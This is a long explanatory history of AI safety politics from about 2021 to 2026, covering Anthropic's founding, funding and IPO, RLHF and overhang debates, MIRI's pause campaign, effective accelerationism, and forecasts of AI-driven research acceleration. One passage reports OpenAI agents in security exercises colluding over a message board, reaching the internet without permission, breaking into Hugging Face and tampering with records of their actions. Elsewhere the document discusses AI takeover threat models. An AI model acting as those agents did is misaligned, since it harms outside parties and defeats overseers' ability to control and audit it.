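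People at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by trial and error in simulated worlds. Ngo doubts that they meant it, since someone afraid of reinforcement learning should hesitate to pioneer a new use for it. Marks thinks the argument looks good in retrospect, because language models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can read and learn a lot about human behavior from text. Both could be right, because people sometimes give a good argument for something they wanted to do anyway. If the language route was safer but also much faster, its advantage depends on how well researchers would have used the lost time.

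### Anthropic

Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI and founded a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021 with several colleagues, including many of the people who had scaled up GPT-3. They wanted to build large models with more attention to safety.

Believers again supplied the money. In May 2021 Anthropic announced $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, including Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In April 2022 it announced another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His companies put in $500 million, or 71 percent of the total from both rounds.

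Tallinn invested for the same reason he had invested in DeepMind, to take the place of investors who cared less about the danger. Moskovitz was already the main funder of AI safety research, through Open Philanthropy, which had also backed OpenAI. Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist who had gone into finance to make money to give away, and his charitable fund treated AI as one of the greatest risks to humanity.

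In April 2022 few people were offering half a billion dollars to an AI company with no product, so most of Bankman-Fried's money probably added to what Anthropic would have raised anyway and paid for research that would otherwise have happened later or not at all. The money turned out not to be his to give: FTX collapsed that November, and a year later a jury convicted him of defrauding its customers. In 2024 the bankrupt company's administrators sold the stake, nearly 8 percent of Anthropic, for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. The largest buyer belonged to a sovereign wealth fund in Abu Dhabi. Bankman-Fried had said he feared AI, but his shares passed mainly to ordinary investors, two years before Anthropic listed on the stock market.

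Anthropic's first paper on alignment, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), described an attempt to train an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". The paper said that earlier researchers had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because no general and highly capable AI had been available, but that large language models had removed the excuse. Ngo finds it absurd to call this tackling alignment, since Anthropic was creating the kind of assistant it then set out to align. The company soon published its own work on RLHF, and later replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from AI.

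Anthropic is the best test of the argument that careful people should lead AI development. A lead helps only if the leader is willing to use it to pause. A careful company six months ahead of its rivals could stop for up to six months to make its system safe before anyone overtook it. But if its success attracted so much money to the industry that everyone's dangerous systems arrived a year sooner, the lost year of preparation would outweigh the six-month lead.

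Amodei has said that in 2022 Anthropic had a usable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it private for fear of speeding up the race. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for this. One of his readers thinks the decision may have been among the most consequential in the history of AI safety, and possibly a mistake, because the public might otherwise have adopted Anthropic's Claude and given the more cautious company more political influence. The decision delayed the first popular chatbot by a few months at most, because OpenAI released its own.

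Anthropic later competed to have the most capable model. Ngo complains that Amodei never publicly discussed his early intention not to advance capabilities, which made it hard for outsiders and staff to object when the company began advancing them. He notes that no employee has publicly resigned over the change. He also argues that Amodei, while at OpenAI, helped create the race that Amodei now gives as a reason for Anthropic to compete.

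### ChatGPT and the other builders

John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Amodei and Christiano, an early attempt to interest ordinary AI researchers in safety. In 2021 he was working on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. The argument persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join. Another OpenAI researcher, replying to Ngo, recalled telling everyone involved that it was obviously bad.

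ChatGPT grew out of that work and the techniques behind InstructGPT. A member of the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and dropped the unreliable browsing. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated it had 100 million users by January, the fastest growth they had seen in a consumer internet product.

Ngo does not remember how the team justified the launch, but he expects they thought someone else would do it if they did not. This reasoning had some basis. Google's researchers had invented the transformer for reasons unrelated to safety, and the start-up Character.AI was already impressing people with chatbots. But Ngo thinks the most likely "someone else" was another group of safety researchers, at DeepMind or Anthropic, with the same excuse.

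The excuse that stopping would make almost no difference can be true for each company alone but false for all of them together. For example, three companies with safety researchers might be due to release a popular chatbot in January, February and March, and the first company without any might manage it two years after the January release. The January company would delay the chatbot's arrival by one month if it held back alone, but all three together would delay it by two years. A researcher who gives this excuse is therefore right only while the other companies refuse to stop. In 2022, many of the people who would have had to agree knew one another, and some had worked on the same team. They might still have failed to agree, or the next builder might have been only weeks behind, but a researcher would need evidence about builders who could not have been persuaded to stop to support the excuse.

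### The overhang

The remaining argument, about "overhang", is the hardest to test. An overhang is unused capacity that people could suddenly exploit, such as a large stock of computer chips that a better program could put to use. According to this argument, if researchers leave a method unexplored, someone will find it later, when more hardware and money are available, and AI will improve abruptly. Researchers who use up the easy gains now would make later progress slower and therefore safer.

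Christiano gave this as one reason not to avoid RLHF. He would much rather the first AI able to transform the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company that has spent only $1 billion can quickly spend ten times as much. He also thinks researchers will do most of their useful safety work on systems that are already close to dangerous, so he cares more about how long that stage lasts than about when it begins.

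Suppose that a dangerous system needs 100 times as much computing power as the first system realistic enough to be worth studying. If companies start early and use four times as much each year, they take 3.3 years to get from one to the other. If they start five years later, with chips and money plentiful, they might take only one. A late start also gives researchers five extra years beforehand, though with nothing realistic to study. Let w be the value of one of those early years compared with a year spent on realistic systems. Waiting is better if

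5w + 1 > 3.3

that is, if w is greater than 0.46. Someone who shares Christiano's view will choose a smaller number and favour the early start. Someone who thinks alignment needs a deep theory, which people can work out without large models, will want to wait.

The result changes if early success brings in more money. If investors respond to a popular chatbot by paying for ten times as much computing power each year, starting early leaves only two years for study, and waiting is better whenever w is above 0.2. Ngo points out that AI investment made up 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also observes that safety-minded people found reasons to speed up one input after another, including algorithms, investment and the recruitment of foreign researchers, each time assuming that some other input would keep progress slow. That assumption fails if they speed up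 every input.

Altman used the argument too. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the hardware overhang. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Whether or not Altman was lying, it is inconsistent to hurry because chips will soon be plentiful while working to make them plentiful sooner.

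Some of Ngo's critics still defend the principle. One argued that even if AI systems begin to improve their own software, they will do so more slowly if they start earlier, when there are fewer chips. Another agreed but thought the timing had turned out about as badly as possible, because self-improvement now looked likely to begin just as hardware spending was rising fastest.

### Jobs at the companies

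Effective altruists also went to work for these companies. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, told readers that AI was among the most pressing problems in the world and advertised jobs at the leading AI companies. In November 2018 it published an interview with Daniel Ziegler, who had dropped out of a doctorate at Stanford, prepared for about six weeks and got a job as an engineer at OpenAI. The interview presented this as a fast way into important work. The next year Ziegler was the lead author of OpenAI's first paper on training language models with human feedback.

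The advice made sense for someone who would do safety work that the company would not otherwise have done, and who could leave if the work changed, but less for someone who would mostly help build the product. In his 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven people in a company of about 400. He thought there were perhaps 300 full-time technical safety researchers in the world and at least 100,000 people working on AI in all.

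Those who took such jobs often reasoned that if they turned one down, somebody less careful would take it. A commenter on Ngo's history called this kind of reasoning "accounting fraud", because people take credit for the good they do but assume that the harm would have happened without them. An honest calculation would apply that assumption to both, so if another engineer would have made the model just as capable, another might also have made it just as safe.

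Status was also a motive. Ngo writes that OpenAI's prestige and influence were a large part of why he joined, and that once there he avoided thinking badly of powerful people. In a reply, Jan Kulveit, who runs a small research group in Prague, described holding back work that might speed up AI. Early in 2023 his group discussed how language models might improve if they had somewhere to write down their thoughts. It did not publish the ideas, to avoid speeding up AI, and continued its theoretical work. The group had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and Kulveit wrote that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". Companies later made a great deal of money from similar ideas.

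By 2026 Marks, who works at Anthropic, was telling people who wanted to improve the world that helping their favourite AI company go faster was very unlikely to be their best option. He suggested independent evaluators, government institutes, or the companies' safety teams.

### The opposite of the stated aim

Ngo says the alignment community planned to make alignment advance faster than capabilities, but that its leading members helped to do the reverse. He calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goal "pessimization". His strongest evidence is that self-described alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all scaled up language models and then applied RLHF to them. He accuses people of making excuses for what they already wanted to do, and their colleagues of being too timid to challenge them, and he says nobody should trust such a community with great power.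 He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

Christiano had replied to part of this before Ngo wrote it. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, he argued that RLHF was not very important commercially and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, or a few days.

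Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought that a free and convenient chat window mattered more than the training method. Their views turned out to be closer than they had seemed when Habryka explained that he put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the extra $10 billion 2 to 5 percent of the total. Christiano estimated that without the launch, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the money would have a larger effect than this suggests, because so much of it would go directly towards AGI.

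Their estimates are informed guesses, and the public evidence on RLHF is mixed. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Ngo cites this against Christiano, but he treats the larger model as one trained to imitate good answers. The paper's summary compares InstructGPT with GPT-3 itself, which had no such training, so the result does not show how much RLHF adds to imitation. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluator METR, told Ngo that the figure was probably inflated, because OpenAI had trained the model to please the same people who judged it. Habryka's best example was the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which insulted and threatened users. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on another commenter's guess.

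Christiano's stronger argument was that others would have done the work anyway. He said Schulman's team turned to language models because GPT-3 was so successful, and would have built something equally good without his research. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that he should. If so, Christiano himself may have sped the work up by a few days, while all the safety researchers together sped it up by much more.

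Some of Ngo's readers offered a simpler explanation than self-deception. They said that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, especially while the models were weak, and that anyone who warns about a powerful technology will attract some people who want to build it. On this view, the community might have had no better option. This would also explain why capabilities gained more, but it explains less well why people kept calling the work alignment.

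Ngo's critics and supporters also compared the outcome with different alternatives. One critic doubted that AI systems of today's ability would be better aligned if the safety community had never existed, and Ngo's supporters largely agreed. But they thought a safety community that had stayed out of capabilities work would have achieved more alignment by the time AI reached its present level. Both views could be right, since the community could have made AI safer than it would otherwise have been and still have done much worse than it could have.

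Others think the world is better off with Anthropic. They say a different company in its place would have done less safety research, warned less openly about AI taking control from people, and given less support to a pause. Ngo worries that Anthropic's staff can justify almost anything by assuming the world needs Anthropic to be powerful. If the time comes for a pause, they may decide that the company is too important to lose ground.

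The companies have unpublished evidence that could settle much of this. OpenAI could publish data on how people used otherwise identical chatbots trained with and without RLHF. Researchers could check how many of the safety findings from the largest models they can reproduce on models available a year earlier. If they can reproduce nearly all of them, safety research did not need the frontier models. The progress of companies with few safety researchers, such as Meta, would help show how soon someone else would have built a chatbot, although ChatGPT's success influenced all of them after 2022.

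Motives are harder to establish, and people's memories will not settle the question. The lawsuit over OpenAI made its founders' emails public, but Amodei's "big blob of compute" document and most of the internal arguments over GPT-3 remain private. For future decisions, Ngo proposes that people state publicly, in advance, which beliefs their choices depend on, and say so when one of them turns out to be false.

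## 2022 to 2026: the believers divide over whether to build

By the end of 2022, people who expected an intelligence explosion disagreed about whether anyone should start one. MIRI, which was founded to build the first superintelligence, was moving toward demanding that nobody build one. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were building such systems partly to make them safe. Supporters of a new movement, effective accelerationism, thought the calls for caution were the greater danger. In 2026 all of these groups got data on how much AI was speeding up its own development, which earlier believers had lacked.

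### Measuring the feedback

The most careful attempt to estimate the feedback came in September 2026 from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton. They asked what would happen if AI did all AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed the same. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the effective amount of research labour. Then

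dA/dt = A^(1 − β)E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Once AI does all the work, better software amounts to more researchers, so E grows in proportion to A and the equation becomes

dA/dt = cA^(λ − β + 1)

This is the simple growth model again, with k equal to λ − β + 1. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β.

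They took their numbers from earlier estimates based on the history of three subfields of AI, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. That makes k about 1.39, so each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. Continuing the series would fit infinitely many doublings into about 19 months, much as Yudkowsky's 1996 essay fitted them into four years. Chan and colleagues reject that conclusion because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

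The estimate of k is uncertain. The usual summary figure is the ratio λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Its central estimates in the three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the feedback could easily fade in two of the three. Computing power grew quickly during the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger computers, which would make the ratio too high. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make the ratio too low.

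A shortage of chips could also prevent an explosion, however many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI can already generate about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of text, a day. An AI agent uses around 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, once AI is good enough to replace one. But those AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. The limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest models, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they must.

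In November OpenAI published figures on its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, the share of research tasks the agents completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over. It also reports that every central idea that OpenAI's pretraining researchers named for GPT-6 Astra, its September model, came from people. For the November model, some of the researchers credited OpenAI's coding agent with important suggestions.

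These figures describe the labour that goes into research. Estimating k also requires knowing how much faster the models improved as a result. Judgement may turn out to be the limiting factor. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which a team based at Princeton gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars for computing and six days. The papers' human authors rejected both results. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and answered criticism by adding caveats. Two cases are a very small sample, and the human authors knew that they were judging a machine's work.

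The boldest forecast of the year came from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate by METR, the independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecasters inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November had been below 4 percent under even their most aggressive model. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. By this they mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers without AI.

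Their forecast moved about six years earlier in eleven months. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* reported that at the end of 2025 the same group's model predicted superintelligence in 2034. In November 2026 its members gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Good forecasters change their minds when evidence arrives, but a date that moves this quickly may well move again.

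A speed-up of 1.7 is also weaker evidence about k than it looks. Researchers hand over more of their work to machines every month, and this alone speeds up progress until there is nothing left to hand over. Even if k is below 1, development would still accelerate for a while before slowing down. The 2026 measurements therefore make it much more likely that AI will soon do most AI research, but only slightly more likely that an explosion will follow.

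The energy and technology writer Ramez Naam doubts even the first part. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that the length of real tasks the agents can reliably finish grew far more slowly than the forecasters projected. But he had little data from Anthropic, the company the new forecast mainly relies on, so he and the forecasters may both be right about the data they looked at.

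### MIRI asks everyone to stop

Lifland and colleagues concluded that a pause was "incredibly urgent". MIRI had reached that conclusion years earlier, without any such measurements. At the end of 2020 it announced that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a "Death With Dignity" strategy in a LessWrong post. He thought humanity would almost certainly not solve alignment in time, but that people should still work to improve the odds, even if only slightly.

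In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for despair. The most important is that alignment has to work on the first attempt that matters. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody can learn from one that kills everyone. Researchers can practise on weaker systems, but he expected many of the methods that work on those to fail once a system is clever enough to defeat its makers.

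In the 2000s a donor could hope to fund the theory that would make a superintelligence friendly, but if no theory was coming, money could at best help delay superintelligence. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Musk and Tallinn signed it, but Yudkowsky did not because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

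In 2000 he had opposed bans because they would leave a dangerous technology to rogue states and terrorists. He proposed the airstrike to answer that objection, since a treaty that nobody enforced would have the effect he had feared. In January 2024 MIRI made this its official strategy and prioritized informing the public and governments over research.

Cryptocurrency helped pay for the change. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI about $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave about $4.4 million. MIRI did not run another public fundraiser until late 2025.

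In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Companies grow AI systems by training rather than designing them part by part, so nobody knows in detail what a system is trying to do.
2. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Evolution rewarded people for eating energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them.
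3. A superintelligence with strange goals would use the world's resources to pursue them, and people would die as a side effect.
4. Nobody gets a second attempt.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for an international treaty to monitor all large collections of AI chips. It suggests setting the threshold for monitoring as low as eight of the best chips of 2024.

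The second step is well supported as a warning, since AI systems have repeatedly learned something other than what their trainers meant, but this does not show that the error will always be large enough to be fatal. People invented sweeteners, but most of them still love their children, as evolution selected them to do. Whether a small error becomes fatal depends on how far a superintelligence pursues its goals and whether people can correct it as it becomes more capable. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step, which is much weaker if AI improves gradually. This is why estimates of k matter so much to people who agree about everything else.

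In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The magazine Reason attacked the bill, arguing that it would criminalise some of today's AI. The bill's aim is close to MIRI's, but Sanders had long distrusted AI companies because of their effect on jobs, so it is hard to say how much the book contributed.

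MIRI also gained an ally in Paul Christiano, an old opponent who had developed RLHF and expected a gradual takeoff. He gave three days of talks on the situation that autumn. According to the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano thought AIs might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below one half, and says he has seen no plan that would make a superintelligence built that year likely to go well.

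### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationists ("e/acc") share the hopes Yudkowsky had in 1996 and think he should have kept them. The movement began on Twitter in 2022. Its best-known founder posted as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

Verdon and his co-authors argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy, and that life, markets and intelligence are examples. They see superintelligence as continuing a process as old as life, and think people should help it along. They feel no special loyalty to biological minds, so they would not necessarily consider it a disaster if machines replaced humans.

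This argument's weakness is that a tendency in nature gives nobody a reason to assist it. A forest fire also releases energy very efficiently, but that is no reason to help it spread. Even if intelligence is bound to spread, it might do so in a form that contains nothing people value. Yudkowsky abandoned his own version of the idea when he realized this could happen.

Many supporters make the more practical argument that the main danger is a government or a few companies controlling AI, and that safety rules make this more likely because only large companies can afford to comply. They also argue that if many people own powerful systems, the systems can check one another. OpenAI's founders argued much the same in 2015, and the argument still depends on a gradual takeoff.

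The movement's most prominent backer is Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress, and described deaths that faster AI development could have prevented as a form of murder. Earlier that year he had written that AI is mathematics and code, and so will not come alive and want to kill anyone. The accelerationists expect machines to become agents in their own right, so he supports their policies without accepting all their premises.

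Verdon's AI chip company, Extropic, whose name resembles that of the Extropians, raised $14.1 million in 2023. The movement's allies put far more money into politics. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action.

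### Building in order to steer

Anthropic has stated its reasons for building most fully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. He adds that a company that does these things well can also get its rivals to do the same, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

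He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. The safety researchers of 2018 to 2022 faced the same trade-off on a much smaller scale. Although outsiders can count the practices that rivals have copied, they cannot know how much later dangerous systems would have arrived without Anthropic.

Amodei changed his mind about the pace of AI development and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development noticeably that summer, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents separate security exercises. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The damage was small,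 but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that governments then seek terms with China. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and people would lose its benefits. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, since researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. With current models, he believed, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

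MIRI doubts that such lessons will carry over to a superintelligence. But even on his own terms, Amodei's case against a pause has a problem, because the speed limit he wants would also fail if China or a careless company ignored it. Inspectors would find it harder to check whether a lab is progressing too fast than whether it is training a large model. If governments can enforce a speed limit, they can probably enforce a halt. Amodei's stronger reasons for preferring a limit are that more companies and countries would accept it and that he thinks alignment can be solved without a halt. Mowshowitz had complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei, in an earlier essay, asked people to take extinction seriously while ruling out measures that would require large sacrifices.

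In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he objected to Amodei as the messenger. He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he did not think the industry should regulate itself.

OpenAI has tried several ways to let safety concerns constrain its development of AI. In November 2023 its nonprofit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. The board did not cite safety as a reason. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. In July 2023 OpenAI had also promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

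By September 2026 OpenAI was aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company also says it does not know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) notes that over the same weekend Pachocki asked companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules compulsory.

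Pachocki later proposed a specific limit on AI development. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* explains that the limit uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower score means a better model. Companies would agree not to go below a set score until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. On OpenAI's logarithmic version of the scale, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and striking abilities in mathematics and hacking appeared below 0.8. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If so, nobody knows where to set the limit either, although a limit in roughly the right place could still give companies more time.

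Sutskever tried to escape the commercial pressure altogether by founding Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They said the company's only goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that it would sell nothing until it had built one. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. This plan was close to the Singularity Institute's in 2004, but it had far more money behind it. The company raised $1 billion in September 2024 and about $2 billion the next spring, at a valuation of $32 billion. One of its investors was Andreessen Horowitz, which was also funding the campaign against safety laws.

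A company without products avoids the pressure to release them early, but its investors still expect a return, and the public learns nothing from its work until it is finished. By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure of the plan. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that it might be valuable for people to see powerful AI gradually, because they find it hard to imagine. Gross had already left for Meta.

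On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

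### Where the camps part

Three questions separate people who expect an intelligence explosion:

| Camp | Can people align a superintelligence in time? | Is a worldwide halt possible? | Does it help if a careful group is first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Almost certainly not | Yes, by treaty | No, everyone dies whoever builds it |
| Anthropic | Probably, with more time | No, but a slowdown may be | Yes |
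| Effective accelerationists | There is little need to | No, and trying is harmful | No, many builders are safer than one |

MIRI and Anthropic disagree mainly about the first question. Anthropic and the accelerationists disagree about the third, because a lead is worth having only if the leading company's care changes the outcome. MIRI and the accelerationists both think it hardly matters which company wins, but for opposite reasons.

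A company's decision depends on all three answers at once. Let a be the chance of a good outcome if a careful company stays at the front, b the chance if it quits and the others continue, and g the chance if everyone halts until the problem is solved. Suppose that quitting brings about such a halt with probability h. Then it should quit if hg + (1 − h)b is greater than a, which means

h > (a − b)/(g − b)

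An optimist might put a at 90 percent, b at 80 and g at 98. The optimist should then quit only if quitting has at least a 56 percent chance of producing a halt, which no single company could expect. A pessimist might put a at 5 percent, b at 2 and g at 50, and should quit if the chance is at least 6 percent. An accelerationist thinks a halt would make things worse, so no value of h would justify quitting. People can therefore agree that a halt is unlikely and still disagree about whether to work for one.

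A company can also build AI while campaigning for a slowdown, as Anthropic says it is doing. The campaign is more credible from a company with something to lose from a slowdown, but every new model the company releases gives its rivals another reason to hurry.

### Jacob Coxon leaves

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that he was leaving the industry.

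He had joined Anthropic that same year because of its reputation for safety. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, relaying an interview in the Wall Street Journal, says he found the company's safety work sincere but had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it well but wanted to build such AI first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

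The reply that drew the most attention came the next day from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he said "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but he wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

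His figure is a personal judgement, not the result of a calculation. Unusually, the two men made opposite choices while agreeing about nearly everything, including the danger and the sincerity of their colleagues. Coxon was optimistic that companies could coordinate, and thought that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more feasible. He was less confident about preventing a global race, which he said might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models. Someone that hopeful about an agreement has a reason to stop building and demand one, whereas a less hopeful person can conclude that their time is best spent making the next model a little safer.

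Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* notes that Coxon did not expect his departure alone to slow the race. Anthropic did not comment at first. Another of its safety researchers had left earlier in the year to write poetry, warning that the world was in peril. Such departures had been much more common at OpenAI, however.

People who stayed had begun calling for restraint before he left. In July, Amodei, Pachocki and other senior researchers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They said that the world might need the option to buy time and that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone, as Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports. Amodei's essay appeared within a week of Coxon's resignation, and Altman publicly agreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's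 3 steps to pace AI development*. By the middle of September, the heads of the two companies Coxon had accused of racing were both saying that the race was too fast, though neither company had stopped.

### The believers become rich

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering ever, and it closed its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Singh, in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, traces its valuation from $461 million in the 2021 round led by Jaan Tallinn, through $3 billion in the round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, to $965 billion in May 2026. No venture-capital firm led a round until 2023. The two earlier rounds, both led by believers, together raised about 1 percent of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May 2026.

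Entrepreneur's *Anthropic's $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever* calculates that FTX's former stake would have been worth about $37 billion at the offer price, 74 times what FTX paid for it. Investors in Tallinn's round paid much less per share, so those who kept their shares earned a return several times higher.

Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds shares that could be worth $20 billion or more. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay of January 2026, Amodei wrote that all seven had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At that price the pledges come to at least

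7 × $20 billion × 0.8 = $112 billion

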